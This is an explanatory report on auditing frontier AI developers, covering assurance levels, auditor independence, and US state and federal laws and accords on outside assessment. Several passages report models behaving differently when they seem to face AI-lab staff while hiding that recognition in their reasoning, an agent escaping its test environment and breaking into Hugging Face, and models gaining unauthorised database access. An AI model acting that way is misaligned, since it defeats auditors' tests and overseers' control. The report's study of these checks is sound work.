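**AAL-2** provides moderate assurance. Over several months or more, the auditors study one or more systems and the company's wider practices. They see some of the models' internal workings, read the unredacted safety arguments and records of decisions, and interview staff from several departments. They also re-run some of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one in use. They still assume that their samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them. Readers may conclude that, in the areas examined, the company did what it said and did not present only its best results.

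**AAL-3, high assurance.** The lead auditor stays for years and can examine any system, process or decision. Auditors have full access to the models and training data, and automated monitoring alerts them to changes. The auditors assume that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. Readers may conclude that the company's claim is very likely true. However, anyone who believes the company would take every chance to cheat should not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

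**AAL-4 (very high assurance)** is for readers who suspect the company of cheating. Several independently chosen teams use tamper-evident records, check hardware for hidden changes, inspect buildings at short notice and offer rewards to whistleblowers. The paper compares this with verifying an arms control treaty and suggests that AAL-4 could one day support an AI agreement between the United States and China. Readers can conclude that even a well-resourced attempt to deceive the auditors would probably have failed, assuming only that nobody has invented a completely new way to evade the checks and that well-studied cryptography has no undiscovered flaw.

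| Level | Rough cost | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4 | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers because auditors can already carry it out and it gives better evidence than self-assessment. They recommend AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading developers, such as companies that in the past year produced a system within three months of the state of the art. People understand the newest capabilities least, so mistakes about them could do the most damage. AAL-2 is also the highest level within reach, and its auditors rely mainly on evidence they have gathered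 themselves. Brundage and colleagues leave open which level each company should eventually meet.

AAL-1 is a low minimum, and the paper concedes that some professions would not call it an audit. An AAL-1 auditor could easily have accepted Anthropic's summary of its staff survey and missed the gap METR found. An AAL-2 auditor should ask for the original answers.

### One claim at each level

Suppose a developer claims, "Our safeguards stop most attempts to make sexual images of real people without their consent." The auditor and the developer would first have to agree on what counts as an attempt and which products the claim covers. They could take "most" to mean more than half.

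| Level | Evidence the auditor would need | What the auditor could then endorse |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Results from a few thousand test requests, including the small edits to clothing that got past Grok's filters | The tested version blocked most of the auditor's requests |
| AAL-2 | Also a random sample of real images, a repeat of some company tests, and a check that the tested version is in use | The safeguards stopped most misuse in the products and months sampled |
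| AAL-3 | Also tests of every product and customised version, and an alert whenever a filter changes | The safeguards stop most misuse across the company, and the auditor would probably notice if this changed |
| AAL-4 | Also tamper-evident records of all computing, and surprise inspections | The claim holds even if the company has tried to hide an unfiltered version |

The paper lists logs of training and testing as evidence for AAL-2, but not logs of customers' use. Checking this claim requires both, because the share of misuse that the safeguards stop depends on what users try. Suppose the company blocked 900,000 abusive requests in three months and knows of 20,000 that got through, so it reports a success rate of 98%. The product also made 50 million images that nobody flagged. The auditor checks 10,000 of these at random and finds 40 abusive ones, or 0.4%, which suggests that the company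 missed about 200,000 more. The safeguards therefore stopped 900,000 of roughly 1.12 million attempts, or about 80%. Allowing for sampling error, the true figure is probably between 75% and 85%, so the auditor could endorse a claim that the safeguards stop "most" misuse, but not the 98% figure.

Checking the images would expose users' private pictures to the auditor, so the company would need to remove identifying details or have the auditor work on its premises. AAL-4 would probably cost more than it was worth for this claim, but it would make more sense for a claim that safeguards stop people from getting help with a biological weapon.

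### Keeping auditors independent

Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in a company they audit and require the rest of the team to disclose theirs. Auditing firms should keep audits separate from consulting and avoid depending heavily on one client. Other industries often cap one client's share of a firm's fees at 10% or 15%, but AI auditors may need a higher cap because there are so few frontier developers. People should have to wait before moving between auditors and developers, in either direction. Brundage and colleagues also say that payment must not depend on an audit's result, and they call for urgent research into ways to avoid having companies pay their own auditors.

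Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. Companies could correct factual errors in a draft, but their objections would go on record. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor should draw a negative conclusion. This is stricter than practice under the Digital Services Act, where some auditors gave no opinion.

A supervisory body would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Many of the new body's board members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries.

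Even with these safeguards, some experts would not call the auditors "third-party". *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), reserves that term for assessors who have no contract with the company and classes an auditor hired by the developer as a second party. Under the proposal, only AAL-3 and above clearly require the audit's funding to come from someone other than the developer.

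### The industry's account

Developers had set out their own view of outside assessment five months earlier, in the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It describes three functions for outside assessors:

- **Confirmation.** Assessors check the developer's own work. They may re-run a test, examine its design, or follow the reasoning from the results to the decision to release. If a model scored just below a danger threshold, for example, they might repeat that test.
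- **Robustness.** Assessors test the model independently with methods of their own choosing, or attack its safeguards as a malicious user would.
- **Supplementation.** Outside experts help the developer with its internal testing. A biosecurity specialist might design a test that the company lacks the knowledge to write.

Each function has limits, several of which the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges. Re-running tests is expensive, and a model may answer the same question differently each time. Assessors who examine only a test's design will miss errors made in running it. Documents describe how safeguards should work, but the safeguards may work differently in practice. Supplementation can improve a company's tests, but it is not an independent check on the company. A company that mentions outside experts in a system card should therefore state which of these functions they performed.

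The industry's account overlaps with the auditing proposal because AAL-2 auditors would both confirm the company's results and run their own tests. But the two differ on who decides whether to involve outside assessors and how much those assessors see. Under the industry's approach, developers bring in outsiders "where appropriate" and give them "only the minimum information necessary", while protecting training data and model weights. Brundage and colleagues want every frontier developer to be audited, and AAL-3 auditors would have access to both the training data and the models' inner workings. The industry body also allows sufficiently independent employees to carry out some robustness assessments, whereas Brundage and colleagues consider internal auditors too close to the company to give credible assurance.

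Some of this difference comes from subject matter, since the Frontier Model Forum states that its report does not cover broader AI auditing. Limiting the information assessors receive also reduces the risk of leaks. But assessors often cannot tell which information is necessary until they see it, and the company has an interest in defining it narrowly. An AAL-1 audit could work under the industry's rule, but AAL-2 auditors would need to examine records that nobody had selected for them.

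### Scarce experts and missing standards

Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 people who work in or know AI assurance, the practice of checking whether AI systems and their makers deserve trust. Most agreed that the work takes technical skill, knowledge of law and policy, and experience in risk management. Few people have all three, so interviewees preferred teams of specialists. Technical skills may not transfer even from one type of AI to another. One interviewee said that methods for evaluating AI agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models.

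Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, would go further and match every role in the development team with one in the audit team (quoted in Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, *Scientific American*). The small pool of experts also causes political trouble. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with many members who worry about AI catastrophe. Brundage and colleagues suggest enlarging the pool by training academics and graduate students, who often already have the technical skills.

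Buck criticizes the proposal for treating gathering facts and analysing evidence as one job. A security tester who breaks into a company's network needs different skills from someone who judges whether the company's overall safety argument makes sense, and the two need not work for the same organisation. The paper partly addresses this by allowing subcontractors. But a lead auditor who cannot judge the subcontractors' work would have to sign a conclusion without knowing whether that work is sound.

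Auditors also need criteria to assess companies against, but Brundage and colleagues concede that no widely accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for frontier AI. The best-known general standard, ISO 42001, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that a company could meet some of the standard's criteria with either very little work or an enormous amount, and that so wide a range made it "not really useful".

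AI companies may write the missing standards themselves. By September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing an industry standards body, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the talks to a July essay by Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, who proposed a body similar to FINRA, the US financial industry's self-regulator. Developers know the technology best, but an auditor who applies their criteria may judge a company partly by its own definitions, as EY did when it used some of Meta's definitions to audit Facebook.

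### Models that change faster than the methods

Developers may update a model, its filters or its tools within days of an audit. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and the conclusion to expire when those conditions change. Auditors might review a company's safety culture once a year, review each new model when it comes out, and monitor filters automatically and continuously. But nobody has agreed on how large a change should trigger a new review. Auditors would never finish if they had to review every small update, but if small updates never triggered a review, a company could change its product gradually until the audit no longer described it.

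A model may also behave differently with an auditor than with other users. According to Krywko, the non-profit lab Transluce reported in August 2026 that frontier models behaved differently depending on who seemed to be asking. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the person seemed to work at an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but newer models no longer revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. An auditor could compare test results with samples of real use, as in the image example, though this would reveal some problems only after users had encountered them.

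Another problem is that, as AI does more of the research, a company's own staff may not understand the systems they build. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) observes that existing schemes do not check for this. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions under which evaluators work, does not require access to staff. AAL-2 includes interviews, but mainly to learn how the company makes decisions. An auditor could test understanding by asking the engineers responsible for a safeguard to explain, without preparation, how it works and when it fails.

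### Accrediting the profession

Certification shows that a person has met set criteria, while accreditation shows that an organisation is competent to assess others. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors, with basic qualifications and specialist ones in subjects such as biosecurity. Groves and colleagues likewise recommend separate certification tracks, because an expert in one field may be a novice in another.

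Nearly all the people Groves and colleagues interviewed saw benefits in credentials, but they disagreed about who should award them, and many proposed their own organisations. Someone with a general certificate might be tempted to approve a medical or financial system without knowing that field. If experienced auditors see no need for a certificate, having one could come to mark someone as a beginner. Certificates also go out of date as the technology and the law change. Groves and colleagues conclude that accreditation is "not a silver bullet", and two of their interviewees wanted regulators to be able to punish malpractice. Without that power, an accreditation body could do little about an auditor who stopped asking difficult questions after passing the exam.

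### A prototype tried on two systems

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a more standardised procedure that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built and tested. It includes a chart of who is responsible for what, interview questions, a grading table and a report template. Assessors interview everyone from the organisation's leaders to the people the system affects, and collect data, code and documents. They then grade each stage of the work, from the original idea to monitoring after release, as "lagging", "basic", "intermediate" or "industry-leading". Each stage gets separate grades for how the team worked and what resulted. The final report gives the system one of four overall ratings, including one for cases where the assessors had too little access to judge it.

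The team interviewed four people about a private company's tool for labelling documents and seven about a public agency's tool for allocating housing. The company had built its tool partly to show it was doing something with AI, and had not properly consulted the intended users. One employee described "building something that no one was asking for", and the tool never went into use. At the housing agency, a worker who was meant to use the tool had no way to find out how it affected people later. Two experts from financial services also reviewed the procedure and thought professionals could learn it easily.

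The trial shows that structured interviews can find problems that a model test would miss. But Kim and colleagues did not collect the systems' data or performance results, so they never really tested the part of the procedure that grades outcomes. Nor did they check later whether anything at the organisations had improved. Neither system was a frontier model. They also did not interview anyone who needed housing. The housing worker doubted that these people would understand the questions "at all", which suggests that the questions need rewriting before assessors use them with rights-holders.

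### Auditing a human rights claim

The assurance levels describe how sure an auditor is, so they could apply to claims about human rights as well as safety. The list of risks is less suited to human rights because, although it includes sexual abuse images, breaches of privacy and emotional dependence, it does not name discrimination and leaves out AI's broad effects on work. Brundage and colleagues accept that others may adopt their framework with a different scope.

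"We respect human rights" is too vague a claim for anyone to audit, but a company could make narrower ones:

| Claim | Possible standard |
|---|---|
| "We consulted the people most at risk and dealt with the most severe harms first" | The UN Guiding Principles, with the OECD guidance for the individual steps |
| "Our model rates job applicants equally well whatever their first language" | Discrimination law, plus a limit on differences in scores that the auditor sets in advance |
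| "We help the police only when the intrusion on privacy is justified" | Human rights law on necessity and proportionality |

The claim about job applicants is the easiest to audit, because testers can measure differences in scores. For the claim about the police, an auditor could check whether the company's lawyers reviewed each request and whether staff followed their advice. A court would have to decide whether a particular intrusion was lawful.

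The claim about consultation raises the Walmart problem again, since two workshops and two years of fieldwork could both count as consultation. The auditor would need criteria for quality, such as whether the company consulted people who do not use its product and whether anything they said changed the product.

Moving up the assurance levels would not solve this, because each level gives the auditor more access to the company, while much of the evidence about rights lies outside it. An AAL-4 auditor could prove that the records of a consultation were genuine without learning that the participants had been afraid to speak. For human rights claims, higher levels should also require more contact with the people affected. An AAL-1 auditor might read complaints and talk to a few civil society groups. At AAL-2, the auditor could interview a random sample of the people consulted, without the company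 present, and look for groups it had missed. AAL-3 could add a permanent channel for anyone to send evidence directly to the auditor.

Somebody would have to turn the Guiding Principles into criteria this specific, and if developers did it alone, they would be writing the standards used to judge them. The supervisory body that Brundage and colleagues propose would be better suited to the work, provided that some of the board seats for outsiders went to representatives of rights-holders.

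## California's frontier AI law and bills for licensed assessors

Regular audits like those Brundage and colleagues propose will happen only if developers agree to them or a law requires them. The United States has voluntary federal commitments, but most of its binding law so far comes from the states. California acted first when Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. The act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to tell the public how they manage catastrophic risk, but it does not require them to let an outsider check.

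### Who and what SB 53 covers

SB 53 replaced a more demanding bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. He then convened a group of experts, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) set out their approach, "trust but verify". SB 53 was meant to carry out the group's recommendations and was much narrower than the vetoed bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

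The law applies to developers that train a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, ten times the threshold in the EU AI Act. Most duties apply only to "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A start-up that spends heavily on computing but has little revenue therefore has lighter duties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that a state department can recommend new definitions as the technology changes, but only the legislature can adopt them.

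A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help to make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
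- carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user.

An incident must both pass the threshold and fit one of the three descriptions. If an airline used a frontier model to plan routes and a plain error caused a crash that killed 200 people, the death toll would pass the threshold, but the error probably wouldn't fit any of the descriptions.

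### What developers must disclose

A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, protects its model weights and governs its own use of its models. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. It must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, and tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects certain employees who report dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

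Under SB 53, a company's framework must describe its approach to using third parties to assess both catastrophic risks and the company's protections against them. Its report on each new model must state to what extent third-party evaluators were involved. A company that involved none could comply by saying so. The law does not set a minimum level of access for evaluators, protect their freedom to publish or require the company to respond to their findings.

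An earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they followed their own safety protocols, with the results going to the attorney general, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that without that clause, enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. METR found the gap in Anthropic's staff survey by asking questions that no reader of a published framework could have asked, and SB 53 doesn't give anyone outside the company the right to ask them.

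### The first year

During the law's first year, several previously hypothetical dangers were documented. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) cite models that exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. They expect such incidents to become more frequent and more serious.

Singer and colleagues see SB 53 mainly as a way to collect evidence. Legislators who act early may lock in bad rules, but waiting leaves the public exposed, so the law requires companies to disclose what they know and helps officials check it. The law is weaker on checking than on disclosure, because officials receive incident reports and confidential summaries but have no routine way under it to test a model or send in an auditor. As a result, they can compare a company's documents with each other more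 easily than with the company's conduct.

Singer and colleagues say California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also identify choices officials still face, including how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort incoming incident reports.

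The concern about incident reports is justified. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. When an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. OpenAI could therefore have argued that it had no duty to report the break-in.

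Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the Carnegie study, has since joined Anthropic. Michael Chen, another co-writer, joined the office that receives the incident reports, and Dean Ball, an adviser, went to OpenAI. According to the study, they completed their work on it before moving, but the moves show how few experts without ties to the companies California can draw on.

### New York and Illinois

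New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025 and takes effect in January 2027. It closely follows SB 53, with some stricter terms. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, rather than 15 days, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. New York initially passed an audit requirement similar to Illinois's, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), but the final act does not require audits.

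Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Apart from the audit requirement, the three states' laws are very similar, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill.

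According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an Illinois auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the work. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, where it has departed from the requirements and why, and how good its internal controls are. The report must also name the people involved, explain the method and disclose conflicts of interest. State officials can see the full report, and the company gives the public a high-level summary.

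Illinois's audit requirement is a real advance on SB 53, but the auditor mainly checks the company against its own framework. If the framework sets a dangerously high threshold for biological risk and the company follows it, the auditor can report full compliance. Illinois also expects auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which do not yet exist in enough detail for frontier AI. Auditors have some time to develop them. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the act takes effect in January 2027, but the audits are not due to begin until January 2028.

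### How licensed verifiers would work

California's trade associations cited the lack of standards to argue against mandatory audits. In a letter about another bill, they called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said auditors needed credentials, a duty of confidentiality and legal consequences for misconduct. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded that the main obstacle to audits was the absence of rules on who may do them, what standards apply and how auditors stay independent, rather than a lack of interest.

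One approach is for a public body to license private assessors, usually called independent verification organisations (IVOs), after examining their staff, methods and finances. Developers hire a licensed IVO to assess their models or safety practices. The public body can withdraw the licence of an IVO that does poor work. Supporters expect private experts to update their tests faster than legislators can rewrite a statute.

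The Center for Democracy and Technology surveys state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). It accepts that outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in other kinds of expertise, but warns that tests often fail to measure what assessors want to measure and that there is little agreement on which risks matter most. Licensing solves neither problem, since an honest, well-qualified IVO can still use a bad test.

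The most demanding version is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. CAISI would license the IVOs, and large frontier developers would have to hire one twice a year. The IVO would see unredacted records, interview staff and judge both whether the company's framework was adequate and whether the company followed it. This would fix the main weakness of the Illinois audit. If a developer stopped complying or its model posed an imminent threat, the IVO would notify the US attorney general and those of participating states, who could go to court, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Fathom promotes the IVO model and sponsored California's bill.

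In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a different design, in which the law would require developers to engage an evaluator, who would publish a critical review of their risk reports. The developer generally could not restrict what the evaluator published, except to protect confidential information. This would prevent a veto like the one Anthropic held over METR's review that spring. Anthropic also suggested government grants or pooled funding so that evaluators would not depend on money from the companies they review.

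### What a certificate is worth in court

Under the original March 2025 version of SB 813, California's licensing bill, the attorney general would designate private certifiers, and developers of certified models would gain protection from lawsuits. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) explains that certification would be an "affirmative defense" to claims for personal injury or property damage. A developer could defeat such a claim even if the victim proved negligence, unless the misconduct was intentional. The defence would also cover businesses that used the certified model.

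In the committee's example, a company buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not recover damages from the company or the software's developer. The company would also have a reason not to look for problems, because evidence that it knew of them might help to prove intent.

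Consumer Attorneys of California objected that courts already consider whether a defendant followed reasonable safety standards. A company could therefore use a demanding certificate to show that it had taken care, but a weak certificate should not defeat a victim's claim. Three civil society groups added that companies make products safe partly to avoid liability. The committee also feared that certifiers would lower their standards to compete for clients. The certifiers would have audited their own independence, and Fathom, the bill's sponsor, considered itself one of the few organisations likely to qualify.

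Supporters replied that AI changes too quickly for traditional agencies to keep up, and that legal clarity would encourage developers to meet state-of-the-art requirements. State Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, said it would improve safety without "endless red tape". Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* compares AI assurance to financial auditing, which developed shared standards, licences and oversight over decades, usually in response to crises. That history supports licensing but not immunity, because American investors can still sue a company over false accounts that an auditor approved.

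The sponsors' argument about incentives is stronger. Certification was to be voluntary, and few developers may pay for a strict assessment that gives them nothing in return. But legislators can address this by requiring assessments, as Illinois has done, without making victims bear the losses from a certifier's mistakes.

The legal protection shrank as the bill moved through the legislature:

| Version of SB 813 | Effect of an outside assessment on an injury claim |
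|---|---|
| March 2025 | A complete defence, except for intentional misconduct |
| Amendments agreed in April 2025 | A presumption that the developer took due care, which contrary evidence could overcome |
| Law signed in September 2026 | An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the claim |

The successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the presumption had disappeared by 2026. The final wording allows a judge or jury to consider the audit and give it as much weight as it deserves, which is close to what the consumer attorneys wanted.

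### What California enacted, and where other bills stand

The final text of SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for independent verification organizations (IVOs) and procedures for suspending them. An IVO may accept payment at "reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses, but the payment must not depend on the result, and the company may not control the IVO's conclusions. IVOs must report each year on their methods and on relevant changes in their funding.

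The law does not require any developer to hire an IVO. A company might still do so to reassure customers or to have evidence ready for a future lawsuit. Legislators dropped a proposed state commission, with seats for civil society and workers, that would have written the safety standards. The agency must instead convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It has to consult consumer, labour and civil society groups only "as appropriate".

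The table gives the status of each measure, or the latest recorded stage for those not yet enacted.

| Measure | Outside assessment | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Developers disclose whether they used it | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | No audit duty | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| SB 315, Illinois | Annual compliance audit | Signed July 2026; audits from January 2028 |
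| SB 813, California | Voluntary, by state-designated IVOs | Signed 9 September 2026; criteria due by January 2028 |
| AB 2023 and SB 1119, California | Annual child-safety audits of companion chatbots | Each had passed one chamber by August 2026 |
| SB 384 and HB 797, Virginia | A study of the IVO model | Signed April 2026 |
| HB 5222, Connecticut | Voluntary IVO pilot | Passed by the legislature in May 2026 |
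| HB 628, Ohio | IVOs licensed by the attorney general | Introduced in the House |
| Great American AI Act, federal | Twice-yearly assessment by licensed IVOs | Discussion draft, June 2026 |

Fathom (2026) presented Virginia's law as the first to advance the IVO model, although the law only orders a study. The Ohio Legislature's *License artificial intelligence risk mitigation organizations* shows a bill at the earliest stage. The *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) from the law firm Steptoe describes the two chatbot bills, which are unusual in requiring outside audits for a harm that SB 53 would not class as catastrophic. The federal draft would have to start again when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

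### The case for assessing only catastrophes

SB 53, the Illinois act and the federal draft all focus on catastrophic risk. So does a June 2026 proposal by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which would require qualified third parties to test powerful models for cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could speed up the other three. None of these laws or proposals would require assessors to examine discrimination or privacy. The EU's definition of systemic risk excludes many everyday harms, but it does mention fundamental rights.

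One reason for the narrow scope is that assessors are scarce and catastrophic harms are more serious. An engineered pandemic could kill more people than any biased hiring tool could reject. Another reason is that such harm cannot be undone. A rejected applicant can sue and may win compensation, but no court could compensate the victims of a pandemic, and the developer would go bankrupt well before it had paid them. The threat of lawsuits therefore does less to prevent catastrophes, so checks before release matter more.

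Tests for safety risks are also easier to define than tests for discrimination. Evaluators can measure before release whether a model helps novices with laboratory work, but discrimination often depends on how an employer uses the model. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the proposed commission on related grounds, arguing that its seven members could not know enough to set standards for health care, finance, education and every other field.

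Finally, courts need a rule they can apply. SB 53's threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, is clearer than "serious harm to human rights". But SB 53 does not say how probable the harm must be, so a court would still have to decide whether a risk was "foreseeable and material".

### The case for covering rights

The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (May 2025) contrasted the "concrete, common" harms of simpler AI systems with the remote but possibly catastrophic risks of frontier models. Its examples of the former included software that gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally ill White patients. Such harms are better documented than any AI catastrophe, and general-purpose models can now do much of the work of these simpler systems.

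In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) argue that risk depends on people's decisions about which harms to name, measure and put off, not only on the model. They say that companies' lists of risks serve the companies' needs, and that words like "safeguards" and "mitigations" draw attention to technical fixes and away from accountability and remedy. They cite the Hugging Face break-in, which the press blamed on a rogue agent. Independent investigators treated governance as outside their scope, though they described several human decisions that had contributed to the break-in. OpenAI later acknowledged that an internal team had noticed an agent from the experiment using the internet in May.

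The choice of scope can hide responsibility, as the example shows, but this argument works less well for capabilities. Whether a model can design a toxin doesn't depend on the words used to describe it, and a human rights assessor would also need to know.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) argues that an assessment scheme must be designed to examine the most important ways harm arises and the harms that most affect people, and that it must not protect AI companies more than the public. The center's earlier report, *Assessing AI* (2025), also argued for assessments in which assessors can investigate anything and describe their findings however they choose. An Illinois auditor will have less freedom than that, because the statute and the company's framework largely decide what the audit covers.

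### A harm below the threshold

Suicides linked to a chatbot are a useful test of both positions. The illustrative rate used for the teenagers' assistant was one attempt per million users a year. At that rate, a chatbot with 200 million users would encourage about 200 people a year to attempt suicide. That is four times SB 53's figure of 50, but each attempt is a separate incident. The law also doesn't include encouraging suicide in the three kinds of conduct it lists, so the company's framework need not mention it.

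Yet the arguments for a narrow scope mostly favour including this harm. Death is grave and irreversible. Testers can simulate weeks of conversation with a suicidal user before release, and a legislature can set a clear rule about what the chatbot must do. SB 243, a 2025 California law, already requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. SB 53 excludes the harm because it counts each incident separately and lists only three kinds of conduct. None of the four arguments justifies counting 200 separate injuries for less than 51 at once, or leaving encouragement of suicide off the list.

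The case for rights is stronger here because it starts with the people harmed. But a general duty to assess "effects on rights" would not specify how many conversations an auditor should test or what result should count as a failure. The two chatbot bills come closer, since they would require annual audits by auditors who meet professional standards set by the attorney general. Both bills focus on children, though, so an equally vulnerable adult could get no benefit from the audits.

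Defenders of SB 53 can reasonably say that each kind of harm should have its own law, with its own tests and experts, but California's bills on specific harms have tended to lose their audit requirements. Legislators removed audit clauses from SB 243 and from a bill on bias in health care, and Newsom vetoed a children's chatbot bill that had included an audit clause in an earlier draft.

California could instead keep a numerical threshold in SB 53 but count deaths and serious injuries from the same model behaviour over 12 months, and add encouraging suicide to the list of conduct. Together, these changes would cover the chatbot and still exclude minor harms. Proving the chatbot's contribution would be difficult. At the world average rate of about nine suicides per 100,000 people a year, about 18,000 of its 200 million users would die by suicide each year anyway, so mortality figures would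 not reveal its effect. An assessor would have to read conversations and speak to survivors and families, but neither SB 53 nor SB 813 gives an outside assessor a right to see the conversations.

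## The White House accord and evaluators inside the companies

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term Trump now uses for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, which build frontier models, and Nvidia, which supplies most of the chips that run them. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The six companies promised to have outsiders check their safety controls, a step that California's SB 53 does not require.

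### What the six companies promised

Trump published the accord on Truth Social, his social network. It is two pages long, including a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

- **Internal controls** that monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and after release.
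- **An internal team** that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
- **An independent external auditor or evaluator** who assesses whether the controls work.
- **An independent committee of the board** that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

Mascellino lists the risks as cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats, and models that hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed incidents of that last kind. Mascellino does not mention human rights, discrimination, privacy or consultation with the people a model may harm. The list seems open-ended, so a company could add controls against discrimination without breaking the accord, but nothing encourages it to do so.

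The executives also backed data centre expansion on the day of the signing, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). People who live next to a planned data centre would be among the first consulted in a human rights assessment, but the accord's auditors have no reason to speak to them.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense, and agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

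### The December deadlines

The accord gave no dates, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the government's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The White House published them on 3 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The published list names SpaceX, whereas Elon Musk signed the accord for xAI.

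| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Give some of its own staff the job of watching over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Say which technical safety controls it plans to introduce, and when |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that it is complying |

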